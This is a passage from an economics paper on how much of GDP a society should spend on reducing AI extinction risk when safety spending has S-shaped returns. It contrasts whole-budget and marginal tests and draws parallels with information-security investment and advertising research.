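Comparing the logistic with Jones's exponential curve shows how much of this depends on shape alone. Both curves remove about half of the removable risk at 10% of GDP, so their net gains there are nearly the same, 0.193 on the logistic and 0.194 on the exponential. At 5% of GDP, the exponential gives a gain of 0.126, while the logistic gives a loss. At their best budgets, the logistic gives a larger gain, 0.405 against 0.218, because it removes 96% of the removable risk rather than 67%. Those budgets, 15.3% of GDP for the logistic and 15.8% for the exponential, are close only because the example puts the logistic's midpoint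 at 10%. If the midpoint were at 20%, the logistic's best budget would be 24.9%.

On this curve, unlike Jones's, the starting budget determines where marginal adjustments lead. A planner who starts anywhere above the trough ends up at 15.3%, and one who starts anywhere below it ends up at zero.

### The whole-budget test

A planner can avoid these problems by first asking whether any complete budget is better than nothing. Spending x beats spending nothing if its total benefit exceeds its total cost:

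B·G(x) > x/(1 − x)

Dividing both sides by G(x) gives

B > [x/(1 − x)]/G(x)

The right-hand side is the average cost of safety, which is a budget's total cost divided by the amount of G it buys, where one unit of G is all of the removable risk. The inequality has to hold for only one budget, so we need only compare B with the lowest average cost on the curve. Some positive budget beats zero if B is above that minimum, and none does if B is below it.

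In the worked example, the average cost is 3.58 at a budget of 2% of GDP and 1.57 at the trough. It falls to 0.61 at the break-even budget, where it equals B by definition, and to 0.22 at the midpoint. It reaches its minimum of 0.174 at 12.9% of GDP, then rises to 0.188 at the peak and 0.251 at 20% of GDP. Spending passes the test because B is 3.5 times the minimum average cost.

The lowest point has a simple interpretation. Setting the derivative of the average cost to zero gives

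[1/(1 − x)²]/G′(x) = [x/(1 − x)]/G(x)

The left-hand side is the marginal cost of safety, the cost of one more unit of G. So average cost is lowest where it equals marginal cost. Buying another unit lowers the average while that unit costs less than the average so far, and raises it once the unit costs more. The textbook chapter *10.1 Reactions of Competitive Firms* proves the same result for a firm's production costs.

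A firm deciding whether to produce faces the same problem. The value B corresponds to the price of the product, G to the quantity produced and x/(1 − x) to the variable cost of producing it. McGraw Hill's *Profit maximization*, a textbook note, explains that equating marginal revenue with marginal cost may give only a local maximum, so the firm also has to check its profit at zero output. This check leads to the shutdown rule, which the whole-budget test applies to safety. Under the rule, a competitive firm produces where price equals marginal cost if the price is above the minimum average variable cost, and otherwise produces nothing.

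The planner uses the test to decide whether to spend, and then the first-order condition to find the amount. If some budget has a positive net gain, N must be highest at a positive budget, and the upper solution is the only peak there. The best budget is usually larger than the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. In the example, the ratio peaks at 3.5 when the budget is 12.9% of GDP, and the next dollar still returns 3.5 times its cost. Raising the budget to 15.3% lowers the ratio to 3.2 but increases the net gain from 0.371 to 0.405.

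The second-order condition cannot replace the test, as a smaller B shows. Suppose spending could remove only a tenth of the extinction risk instead of half, so that B is 0.122. The net gain still has a local peak at 12.0% of GDP, which satisfies both the first-order and second-order conditions. But the net gain there is −0.043, so spending nothing is better. In the example, the peak is worse than spending nothing whenever B lies between 0.082, the lowest marginal cost of safety on the curve, and 0.174, the lowest average cost. Below 0.082, the first-order condition has no solution, because even the most productive dollar costs more than it is worth.

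That last case arises at a 1% risk when costs are counted over all ten years. B is then only 0.061, so the best budget is zero on this curve too. At a 5% risk, with costs counted the same way, B passes the whole-budget test.

### How the two tests come apart

By the marginal test at a zero budget, the first dollar is worth spending if B exceeds 1/G′(0), the marginal cost of the first unit of safety. Under diminishing returns, this test gives the same answer as the whole-budget test. On Jones's curve, the average cost of safety is lowest at the start, at 1/6.93, or 0.144, and rises as the budget grows.

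With increasing returns, the two thresholds differ, and they differ more when the curve is steeper. All the logistic curves below have their midpoint at 10% of GDP.

| Safety curve | First dollar is worth spending if B exceeds | Some budget beats zero if B exceeds | Budget with the lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Jones) | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0% |
| Logistic, k = 20 | 0.42 | 0.250 | 12.8% |
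| Logistic, k = 60 | 6.74 | 0.174 | 12.9% |
| Logistic, k = 200 | 2.4 million | 0.136 | 11.5% |
| Step at 10% of GDP | no value is enough | 0.111 | 10% |

For k = 60, the marginal test requires a B almost 39 times as large as the whole-budget test does. As the logistic curve gets steeper, the first dollar becomes harder to justify but a complete budget becomes easier to justify, because a budget slightly above the midpoint removes almost all of the removable risk. In the limit, the curve becomes a step, a budget of m removes all of the removable risk, and the whole-budget test becomes B > m/(1 − m). Marginal benefit is then zero on both sides of the step, so the first-order condition has no solution even if the benefit of spending m far exceeds the cost.

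The midpoint affects the whole-budget test more than the steepness does. With k held at 60, moving the midpoint from 10% to 20% of GDP raises the required B from 0.174 to 0.344. Moving it to 30% raises the required B to 0.562, which is still below Jones's baseline of 0.61. The baseline fails the test once the midpoint passes about 32%. A planner who suspects a threshold therefore needs a rough estimate of what clearing it would cost, and the productivity of the first few dollars is very little help in making that estimate.

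### The tangent construction

A graph can also show the whole-budget test. Its horizontal axis is the cost of lost consumption, x/(1 − x), and its vertical axis is the share of removable risk removed, G. An S-shaped safety curve starts almost flat at the origin, then climbs steeply and levels off. The slope of a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve is the amount of safety per unit of cost at that budget, so a steeper line means a lower average cost of safety.

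For a small budget, the line from the origin to the curve is shallow. As the budget grows, the line gets steeper until it just touches the curve. This is the steepest line from the origin to any point on the curve. In the worked example, it touches at a budget of 12.9% of GDP and has a slope of 5.74, or 1/0.174.

A second line from the origin, with a slope of 1/B, marks where benefit equals cost. For B = 0.61, the slope is 1.64, and the safety curve is above this break-even line between 6.7% and about 38% of GDP. Budgets in that range are better than spending nothing, while smaller or larger ones are worse. The curve rises above the line only if the line is flatter than the tangent, which is the same condition as the whole-budget test.

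On the graph, the first-order condition holds where the curve runs parallel to the break-even line, which happens at two budgets, 4.2% and 15.3% of GDP. At 15.3%, the curve is farthest above the line. At 4.2%, it is below the line, and a small change in the budget in either direction brings it closer.

Bobtcheff and colleagues, following work by Ginsberg in 1974, use the peak of average benefit to study how to divide a fixed sum among several projects with S-shaped returns. They show that if the sum is too small to bring any project to its best average return, all of it should go to one project. In their worked example, average return peaks at a budget of 0.816, past the inflection point at 0.613. The peak comes later because the dollars just past the inflection point are still more productive than the average of those before them. For the same reason, average return in the safety example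 peaks at 12.9% of GDP, while the inflection point is at 10%.

Udell and Boyd use the tangent in an algorithm for optimising a sum of many S-shaped functions, which is hard because each function can have its own troughs. They replace each curve with the tangent line up to the point where the two touch. The resulting shape has no region of increasing returns, so a computer can reliably solve the simplified problem, and the answer sets an upper bound on the true one. They test the method on a bidder with a limited budget for 36 goods, whose chance of winning each good is an S-shaped function of the bid. In the solution, almost every good gets either the minimum bid or a bid in the range of diminishing returns. While returns are increasing, each extra dollar adds more to the chance of winning than the last, so the bidder does better to bid past that range or stay at the minimum than to stop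 partway.

For a single safety budget, the best choice is zero if the break-even line is steeper than the tangent. If the line is flatter, the best budget is at the upper point where the curve runs parallel to it, which is always beyond the point where the tangent touches the curve. In the worked example, no value of B makes a budget between zero and 12.9% of GDP the best choice.

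## How the best budget jumps from zero to a large amount

Stakes can change gradually, for instance when forecasters revise their estimate of the risk, but the best budget in the worked example jumps between zero and 12.9% of GDP. We can find where it jumps by varying the baseline risk δ₀ and keeping everything else as in the example. Half of the risk is still removable, so B is 61 times δ₀.

### Four ranges of risk

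The previous section found three critical values of B on this curve: the lowest marginal cost of safety (0.082), the lowest average cost (0.174), and the marginal cost of the first unit (6.74). Dividing these by 61 gives one-time extinction risks of 0.13%, 0.29% and 11%, which separate four ranges of risk.

Below 0.13%, even the most productive dollar costs more than it is worth, so the net gain falls steadily as the budget grows, and its only peak is at a budget of zero. Between 0.13% and 0.29%, dollars spent near the midpoint are worth more than they cost, so a second peak appears at around 12% of GDP. Spending nothing is still better, because the gains from those dollars don't make up for the losses on earlier ones.

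The large budget becomes the best choice once the risk passes 0.29%, the switching point. Spending nothing remains a local peak until the risk reaches 11%, because the first dollar returns less than it costs. Above 11%, the first dollar is worth spending, and the large budget is the only peak.

| Extinction risk, δ₀ | Best budget, exponential curve | Upper peak, logistic curve | Net gain at upper peak | Best budget, logistic curve |
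|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | none | n/a | 0% |
| 0.2% | 0% | 12.0% | −0.043 | 0% |
| 0.25% | 0.6% | 12.6% | −0.018 | 0% |
| 0.286% | 2.1% | 12.9% | 0.000 | 0% or 12.9% |
| 0.3% | 2.7% | 13.0% | 0.008 | 13.0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 0.117 | 14.1% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 0.405 | 15.3% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 18.0% | 2.81 | 18.0% |
| 12% | 41.3% | 19.4% | 7.05 | 19.4% |

With Jones's exponential curve, the best budget is zero until the risk reaches 0.24%, then rises continuously. With the logistic curve, it stays at zero until the risk reaches a higher level, then jumps to 12.9% of GDP. Increasing the risk fortyfold from that point adds only another 6.5% of GDP, because a budget well past the curve's midpoint already removes almost all the risk that spending can remove.

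These figures use Jones's units, which count the cost of only one year of spending. Counting all ten years multiplies the first two boundaries by ten, to 1.3% and 2.9%. The third boundary disappears because, even if extinction were certain without safety spending, B would be only 6.1, which is too low for the first dollar to be worth spending.

A gentler curve narrows the range of risks in which zero is a local peak but not the best budget. With k = 20 and the original units, the best budget jumps from zero at a risk of 0.41%, and zero stops being a local peak at 0.69%. With k below about 6.4, the best budget rises smoothly from zero.

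Changes in inputs other than risk can also move a planner across the switching point. At a 1% risk, the best budget drops to zero if the removable share falls from 50% to 14%, or if the value of a life falls from $10 million to about $2.9 million. Raising the midpoint increases the best budget until the midpoint reaches about 32% of GDP, when the best budget drops from 36% of GDP to zero.

### What "all" means

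In an all-or-nothing budget, "all" means spending somewhat more than the inflection point, but far less than total income. In the example, the inflection point is at 10% of GDP, and the best budget jumps from zero to 12.9%, which eliminates 85% of the removable risk.

The size of the jump depends on the safety curve and the cost of giving up consumption, but not on the value of survival. At the switching point, B equals the lowest average cost of safety, so the planner moves to the budget where average cost is lowest. If the value of survival were higher, the budget would jump at a lower level of risk, but still to 12.9% of GDP.

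The planner also pays a lot relative to the loss at stake. At the switching point, the budget's cost equals its benefit, which is 85% of the value of removing all the removable risk. So the planner gives up consumption worth 85% of the removable expected loss. At a 1% risk, this share is 30%.

### The precedent in information security

Economists of information security met this jump two decades ago. Their literature starts from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, who asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data, such as a customer list. Let v be the data's vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security. Let D be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. If the firm invests z dollars, the chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the firm's expected net benefit is

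(v − S(z, v))·D − z

This has the same form as N(x), except that the cost is a straight line. The firm is risk-neutral, so each dollar it spends costs it the same as the last.

Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns from the first dollar and study two classes of breach function. In the first, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive security spending is. The best investment is zero until vulnerability, v, reaches 1/(αβD), and then rises smoothly at a decreasing rate. With their values of D = $400,000 and α = 0.00001, and with β = 1, the firm invests nothing if v is below 25%, about $41,000 if it is 50%, and $100,000 if it is 100%.

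In the second class, S = v^(αz + 1), which makes highly vulnerable data very expensive to protect. With the same D and α, the firm invests only when vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. A higher risk can therefore lower the best budget. The safety example excludes this possibility because it keeps G fixed while the risk varies. If whatever made AI more dangerous also made safety research less productive, the best budget could drop back to zero at high risks.

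Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both classes, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vD. An exponential breach function, S = v·exp(−αz), gives the same limit and shows where it comes from. The best investment is then ln(αvD)/α. If y = αvD, the investment's share of the expected loss is ln(y)/y, which peaks at 1/e when y = e.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the cap holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. He gave the example of a firm that can buy many independent protections, in whole or in part, each of which multiplies the chance of a breach by some factor. The firm buys the most cost-effective protections first, so later money cuts the remaining risk by a smaller percentage. An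 AI developer choosing from a list of independent safeguards would be in a similar position, but one whose safeguards work only in combination would not.

Gordon and Loeb restrict their model in two ways that limit how far the cap applies to AI catastrophe. They exclude catastrophic losses because they consider risk-neutrality unrealistic for such losses. They also assume that the firm already has some security in place, so new spending carries no fixed cost. They note that a fixed cost would widen the range of low vulnerabilities over which the firm invests nothing.

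A fixed cost can also cause a jump, even if the breach function isn't S-shaped. Suppose the firm in the first example must spend $10,000 to set up a security team before any other spending has an effect. Investing is then worthwhile only if vulnerability exceeds 43%, and at that point the best investment is about $32,000 on top of the fixed cost.

### Limited and all-out jumps

Kjell Hausken dropped the assumption of diminishing returns in a 2006 article. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) summarises the article's comparison of breach functions with different shapes. The shape determined whether the best investment changed smoothly or jumped as vulnerability increased, and for some shapes it exceeded 37% of the expected loss.

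One of Hausken's functions is the logistic formula from Willemson given in the previous section, S = v/(1 + γ(exp(φz) − 1)). With this function, Hausken found that the best investment is zero at low vulnerability, jumps to a positive level at intermediate vulnerability, and then rises more and more slowly. He called this a limited "bang-bang" pattern, a term from control theory for switching between extremes.

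For example, suppose D is again $400,000. With γ at 0.01 and φ at 0.0001 per dollar, the inflection point is at about $46,000.

| Vulnerability, v | Expected loss, vD | Best investment | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 18.6% | $74,600 | $0 | 0% |
| Just above 18.6% | $74,600 | $62,700 | 84% |
| 50% | $200,000 | $74,900 | 37% |
| 100% | $400,000 | $82,400 | 21% |

The firm's best budget again jumps from zero to an amount past the inflection point, more than twice what the cap would allow. Even at 100% vulnerability, the first dollar spent saves the firm only 40 cents.

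Hausken found a more extreme result for constant or increasing returns, where the best investment jumps from zero to the maximum useful amount. With constant returns, every dollar lowers the chance of a breach by the same amount, so either every dollar is worth spending or none is. The firm therefore spends nothing or eliminates the risk entirely. At the switching point, complete security costs as much as the whole expected loss.

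With increasing returns, each dollar is more productive than the one before, so stopping partway makes even less sense. Hausken (2014), in *Returns to information security investment*, interprets this as the case where only substantial spending deters most attackers.

An all-out jump requires every dollar spent to be an equal sacrifice. That is a reasonable assumption for a firm spending a small part of its wealth, but not for a society giving up a tenth of its income. If safety spending had constant returns and 20% of GDP would remove all the removable risk, the best budget in Jones's model would still rise smoothly, from zero at a risk of 0.33% to 20% of GDP at a risk of 0.51%. Each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, so the first dollar becomes worth spending at a much lower risk than the final one. Limited jumps are therefore more relevant to a national safety budget.

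### The cap fails without an S-shape too

Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the best investment can exceed 37% of the expected loss even when returns diminish throughout. Spending above that level therefore doesn't show that returns are increasing. In his model, the probability of a breach is v(1 − z/b)^k for spending z up to b, which removes the risk completely. If k is greater than one, returns always diminish, and the best investment can be as much as ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss.

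Gordon and Loeb require the function's second derivative to be continuous, which restricts k to values above two. The share can then come arbitrarily close to 50%. Without that requirement, k can approach one, and the share then approaches 100%. Gordon and Loeb also require that no finite budget remove all the risk, but Willemson explained how to meet this condition by changing the tail of his function, without affecting the result. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, accepts that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's conditions do not hold.

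When k is close to one, Willemson's function also produces almost a jump. At k = 1.1, the best investment is zero until the expected loss reaches 91% of b. When the expected loss equals b, the best investment is already 61% of b. A 10% increase in the expected loss thus takes the firm from spending nothing on security to spending a large amount, even though each dollar achieves less than the one before. An observer with rough data could easily mistake this for evidence of S-shaped returns.

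The best budget can also jump when the breach function is log-convex, if the attacker can respond. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) finds the abrupt changes described earlier even with a log-convex breach function for each attempt. It uses the term "price of deterrence" for the level of spending at which the attacker gives up.

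In one of their examples, a breach is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, and each attempt succeeds 75% of the time if the defender does nothing. By their formulas, an undefended system has an expected loss of 9.28. Full deterrence costs 6.88, or 74% of that loss, so it is worth buying. Under Gordon and Loeb's formula, which ignores the attacker's response, the defender would spend only 1.74 and bear a total cost of 8.61, including losses from the breaches that still occur.

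All of these results start from an assumed curve. The only empirical support Willemson found for any breach function was a study of computer viruses by Tanaka and Matsuura, which compared Gordon and Loeb's two classes. Both classes have diminishing returns, so the comparison couldn't have detected an S-shape.

### What a jump does to policy advice

Near the switching point, the recommended budget is very sensitive to assumptions. If two advisers agree on everything except the risk, which one puts at 0.28% and the other at 0.30%, the first will recommend spending nothing and the second will recommend 13% of GDP. It matters little which of them is right, even though their disagreement seems fundamental, because the two budgets are almost equally good at either level of risk.

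If the large budget is held at 12.9% of GDP, its cost is fixed at 0.148 and its benefit is proportional to the risk. The two are equal at the switching point. If the true risk is 10% higher than at that point, the benefit exceeds the cost by 10%, and spending nothing forgoes a net gain of about 0.015. If the true risk is 10% lower, choosing the large budget causes a net loss of the same size.

The next table gives the loss from each choice, compared with the best budget for the true risk.

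| True extinction risk | Loss from spending nothing | Loss from spending 12.9% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.096 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.25% | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.286% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 0.008 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.5% | 0.117 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.405 | 0.034 |
| 2% | 0.998 | 0.107 |

In Jones's units, a loss of 0.008 is about as bad as giving up 0.8% of GDP, and a loss of 0.405 is as bad as giving up 29%. Someone who spends 12.9% of GDP on a risk that turns out to be negligible can lose no more than the budget's cost, 0.148, but the loss from spending nothing has no such limit and grows with the true risk.

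A near-tie is also only as reliable as the calculation behind it. If the planner had overlooked half of the value of survival, the correct B at the apparent switching point would be 0.348 instead of 0.174. Spending nothing would then lose 0.157, more than the whole cost of the large budget. Before treating the choice as unimportant, a planner needs to check whether plausible errors are small compared with the distance to the switching point. Estimates of AI risk vary by far more than the 0.02 percentage points between the two advisers.

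When costs are counted over all ten years, the best budget jumps from zero to a large amount at a risk of 2.9%. The lower of the two survey medians that Jones cites is 5%, less than twice that level. At a 5% risk, spending nothing is as bad as giving up about 10% of GDP in each of the ten years. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% would instead recommend spending nothing.

At the switching point, zero and the large budget are nearly tied, but budgets in between are worse. Suppose the two advisers compromise on 6.5% of GDP. That would remove only about 10% of the removable risk and lose 0.051, which is as bad as giving up almost 5% of GDP for nothing. Both advisers would consider this budget worse than either of their own proposals. Splitting the difference is sensible when returns diminish, because moderate budgets then do moderately well.

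## How marginal analysis can recommend zero below a threshold

Governments and companies usually set a safety budget by asking whether spending a little more or a little less than they do now would be better. When returns are S-shaped, this habit can lead them to spend nothing even though a large budget would be far better. The mistake can arise when analysts measure returns, when a computer searches for the best budget, or when authors report their findings.

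### Measuring returns at the current budget

If the society in the worked example, which faces a 1% extinction risk, spends 4% of GDP on safety, one more unit of spending has a marginal benefit of 0.95 and a marginal cost of 1.09, so marginal analysis recommends a cut. The marginal benefit falls to 0.53 at 3% of GDP, 0.30 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%, while the marginal cost stays just above one. Each cut therefore widens the gap between marginal cost and marginal benefit, and marginal analysis keeps recommending cuts until spending reaches zero.

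Each of these cuts reduces the net loss compared with spending nothing, which falls from 0.027 at 4% of GDP to 0.009 at 1%. An auditor who reviewed the cuts one by one would approve them all and see no sign that spending 15.3% of GDP would produce a net gain of 0.405.

At 5% of GDP, the marginal benefit of 1.66 exceeds the marginal cost of 1.11, so a country applying the same test would keep raising spending until it reached 15.3%. Yet 4% and 5% are almost equally bad as final budgets. Two countries with the same risk, safety curve and decision rule could end up at zero and 15.3% because one started at 4% and the other at 5%.

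A less obvious version of the error involves Jones's back-of-the-envelope formula. Its first factor is an elasticity, the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. Jones guessed 0.01, but a careful analyst might prefer to measure it.

Suppose current spending is 0.1% of GDP and the true curve is the logistic from the worked example. The measured elasticity is then about 0.00008. With Jones's 1% risk and value of life of 180 years of consumption, the recommended budget is 0.014% of GDP, or 0.010% with the 122 years left after scaling and discounting. Either way, the analyst advises cutting the budget by roughly nine tenths. Measuring again at the new budget leads to another cut of about the same proportion.

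The formula behaves this way because the elasticity depends on current spending. At small budgets, the recommendation is close to current spending multiplied by its marginal benefit, here 0.1% times 0.096. On Jones's exponential curve, repeating the calculation still leads to the true optimum, 15.8% of GDP. Starting from 0.1% and updating every factor in each round, the formula gives 0.4%, then 1.7%, 5.9% and 13.4%, and converges soon after.

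In the scenarios that Jones solves fully, the elasticity at the best budget ranges from 0.058 to 0.70. On the logistic curve, it is 0.34 at the best budget, more than 4,000 times its value at a budget of 0.1% of GDP.

Jones's rule of investing nothing when the first dollar brings less benefit than it costs also relies on diminishing returns. In the worked example, following the rule would mean rejecting a budget whose benefit is more than three times its cost. Anyone who puts an S-shaped curve into the model also has to replace the rule.

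### Small pilots and cost-effectiveness estimates

Funders often try a programme on a small scale before paying for a large one. On the worked example's curve, a pilot costing 0.1% of GDP removes 0.015% of the removable risk and returns about nine cents of benefit per dollar. Spending 12.9% of GDP would remove 85% of the removable risk and return $3.50 per dollar, but an evaluator who scaled up the pilot's result in proportion would expect it to remove only 2%.

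An estimate of cost per unit of risk reduced has the same flaw if the evaluator calculates it from current spending. A funder who ranks programmes this way would put the safety programme near the bottom, even if the figures are accurate. More data from the same small pilot would make the estimate more precise but would not measure how much a larger budget would reduce risk.

Pilots of different sizes are more informative. At small budgets on this curve, marginal benefit doubles with roughly each additional 1.2% of GDP, so comparing several pilots could reveal increasing returns, though the comparison may need a lot of data. *Parameter Identification in Nonlinear Statistical Models* simulated crop yields that respond to weeds along an S-shaped curve. With realistic curvature and noise, it took large samples to reject a hyperbolic curve, which has no S-shape. The benefits of AI safety work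 are also harder to measure than crop yields, because evaluators cannot count averted catastrophes.

With a steeper curve, marginal benefit stays close to zero until the budget is nearer the midpoint. With the midpoint still at 10% of GDP and a steepness of 200, marginal benefit is 0.006 at a budget of 5% of GDP, 0.30 at 7% and 2.2 at 8%. If the curve is a step at 10%, marginal benefit is exactly zero at every budget below it. A planner spending 9.9% of GDP would see the same marginal benefit as one funding a programme that can never work, and would conclude that cuts carry no risk. But spending another 0.1% of GDP would turn a net loss of 0.110 into a net gain of 0.499.

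Models of AI risk also use local figures for calibration. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan assumes that a month of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. That figure applies to one level of effort, so the paper's scenario uses a formula with diminishing returns to estimate the effect of a larger share, although the paper's formal results require only that a larger share produces more knowledge. Anyone who used the 8.3% to set a budget would therefore also be relying on an assumption about returns at other levels of effort.

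### Solvers that stop at the nearest peak

Many optimisation programs work like the planner who adjusts current spending. They start from a guess, move in whichever direction improves the outcome, and stop when no small move helps. Others look for a budget that satisfies the first-order condition. Bisection, for example, takes two budgets at which the marginal net gain has opposite signs and repeatedly halves the interval between them.

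The table shows the results of three methods in the worked example.

| Method | Where it starts or searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing in small steps | 0%, 2% or 4% of GDP | 0% |
| Climbing in small steps | 5%, 10% or 50% | 15.3% |
| Bisection on the first-order condition | Between 0% and 10% | 4.2%, the trough |
| Bisection on the first-order condition | Between 10% and 50% | 15.3% |
| Bisection on the first-order condition | Between 0% and 50% | Cannot start |
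| Comparing budgets 1% apart | 0% to 5% | 0% |
| Comparing budgets 5% apart | 0% to 50% | 15% |

Bisection cannot start on the widest interval because marginal benefit is below marginal cost at both ends. A careless user could take this to mean that no positive budget is worth considering. The search from 0% to 5% compares complete budgets correctly but leaves out every budget that beats zero. Zero is the right answer if society cannot spend more than 5% of GDP, but if 5% is just the largest figure the analyst thought reasonable, the search returns zero only because of that choice.

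An error of this kind has affected published work on AI risk. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends an earlier paper in which Jones weighed AI's effect on economic growth against the risk of extinction. In one exercise, a planner chooses how long to pause AI before deploying it and how long to run it afterwards. Without a pause, running AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and each year of pause lowers that annual risk by about 10% or 20%, depending on the scenario.

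The original results favoured a pause only under fairly restrictive conditions. The risk had to fall quickly during the pause, and the planner had to discount the future lightly or value extra consumption almost as much when people were already rich. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction to the top of the post. The Matlab code had found local optima instead of global ones, and with new code the best pause was longer than zero for some parameter values. The original table and its discussion remain in the post.

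In the model, annual risk falls exponentially with the length of the pause, so the safety curve is not S-shaped. But the planner chooses both how long to pause and how long to run AI afterwards. A longer pause makes AI safer and so worth running for longer, and a longer run makes the pause more valuable. Interactions like this can give the planner's objective several peaks even when each choice has diminishing returns on its own.

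Houlden also compared a six-month pause with no pause, and found that the pause lowered welfare in many cases. The correction does not concern that comparison. But testing one short pause cannot rule out a long one, just as comparing 0% with 4% of GDP cannot rule out 15.3%.

A large simulation could make this error look like a robust finding. Suppose an analyst uses the worked example's curve and draws the extinction risk and the removable share from the same ranges as Jones. The first dollar costs more than it is worth in every combination, so a solver that starts from zero always returns zero. Comparing complete budgets shows that zero is best in only 26% of combinations. Jones's simulations avoid this problem because the exponential curve never has a second peak.

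### Reporting a peak as the optimum

An analyst can also find the upper peak but forget to compare it with spending nothing. At an extinction risk of 0.2%, a paper that reported the upper peak, 12.0% of GDP, as the optimal budget would recommend a budget worse than zero. Readers could detect the mistake only if the paper also gave the budget's total benefit and total cost.

Choi avoids this in a model of AI security by solving the cases of zero and positive AI-specific security spending separately, then checking that the two solutions agree at the boundary. As AI becomes more capable, the firm's best level of deployment changes slope at that boundary but does not jump. With S-shaped returns, the two solutions would usually not meet, so an author would have to compare their net gains to find where one overtakes the other.

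Marginal results also need to be distinguished from comparisons of whole policies outside S-shaped models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The marginal answer applies to an allocation with 50% of computing power in capability research, about 15% in safety and 35% serving customers. At that allocation, taking the extra computing power from customers sacrifices less per unit of hazard removed, provided that customers can later use all the computing power that capability research releases when it ends.

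Which source is cheaper depends on how much customers already give up. In that allocation, they give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period of rapid AI progress. If they give up 34.5% instead, capability research becomes the cheaper source, regardless of how much of the released computing power customers can use.

Gan therefore also compares complete spending rules. A rule that takes all the extra computing power from customers, and uses more of it early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts capability research, though the search covered only some of the possible rules.

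### The reply from marketing research

Marketing researchers have long debated whether sales respond to advertising along an S-shaped curve. Some think the curve's shape below the inflection point seldom affects how much a firm should spend, because a firm that advertises at all usually does best beyond that point. On this view, analysts should focus on locating the inflection point and measuring the curve above it.

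Berger and Weinberg, in *Concave or S-Shaped Sales Response to Advertising*, reasoned that the most profitable level of advertising must lie on a concave part of the curve, so firms may not need to find out whether the whole curve is S-shaped. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary in *A Preview of the Journal of Advertising Research* (2014), they concluded that the best choice in many advertising decisions is not sensitive to the exact formula.

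This advice is good for a planner who has already decided to fund a large safety programme. In the worked example, the choice between 14% and 16% of GDP depends on how much risk the extra 2% removes, and the productivity of the first 5% is irrelevant. Even for this planner, there is an exception when the S-shape is mild, because the rising cost of lost consumption can put the best safety budget slightly below the inflection point.

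The claim that the best budget lies on the concave part of an S-shaped curve assumes that the firm will advertise, because zero is on the convex part. Whether the firm should advertise at all depends on the total gain between zero and the proposed budget, including the gain below the inflection point.

Suppose the extinction risk is 0.5% and the planner considers two possible safety curves. The first is the curve from the worked example. On the second, the first 10% of GDP pays for preparation that removes no risk, and each dollar after that removes as much risk as it does on the first curve. The planner cannot distinguish the curves using measurements above the inflection point, and both have their upper peak at 14.1% of GDP. Spending that much is better than spending nothing by 0.117 on the first curve but worse by 0.035 on the second.

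A reliable estimate of the risk at zero spending and at 14.1% of GDP would be enough for the planner to compare the two budgets, because the shape of the curve between them does not affect the total reduction in risk. Without such an estimate, the planner has to add up the returns on every dollar, starting with the first.

Advertisers can often skip this step because they already know from experience how much spending is effective. Vakratsas, Feinberg and colleagues (2004) argue in *The Shape of Advertising Response Functions Revisited* that established brands find an effective range of spending through early trial and error. Their later sales data contain few observations below the threshold, so a curve with diminishing returns fits the data even if a threshold exists.

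Vakratsas and colleagues looked for advertising thresholds in two changing markets, where they should be easier to see, using ten years of data on 26 brands of sport utility vehicle and 16 of minivan. They compared these with 15 established brands of liquid detergent. Their model allowed for ineffective and effective ranges of advertising, with higher spending making the effective range more likely. They found threshold effects in both vehicle markets but none for detergent. More competitors raised the threshold, and among minivans, a longer time in the market lowered it.

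The evidence is indirect because it depends on which statistical model best fits the sales data. Vakratsas and colleagues point out that when a new brand alternates between high and low advertising, it is hard to tell whether the low periods achieve more than no advertising would. A planner spending 4% of GDP on safety would face the same difficulty.

AI safety is more like the new markets than like detergent. No long period of trial and error has moved safety spending into an effective range, and a planner cannot use the observed frequency of extinction to adjust the budget. The marketing argument is therefore weakest for societies that have not yet decided whether to spend substantially on safety.

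### Checking the whole range

The basic remedy is to compare complete budgets, including zero and budgets far above current spending. This takes little computing when there is only one budget to set. In the worked example, checking 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 50% of GDP takes 11 calculations and finds a budget whose net gain is within 0.001 of the maximum. A much steeper curve or a smaller benefit can leave only a narrow range of worthwhile budgets, so an analyst should repeat the search with finer steps.

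It is harder to find out what a large programme would achieve. Evaluators can ask researchers what staff, computing power and access to models they would need for a programme to work, and how much risk it would then remove. The answers will be uncertain, but they concern the budget under consideration, unlike a precise result from a small pilot.

Exhaustive search becomes impractical when a planner divides money among many programmes. Ten programmes with 11 possible budgets each give about 26 billion combinations. The analyst can instead run a climbing solver from many starting points, including some with large budgets for several programmes, and keep the best result. If the programmes' benefits simply add up, the gap between that result and the upper bound from Udell and Boyd's method is the most that further searching could gain.

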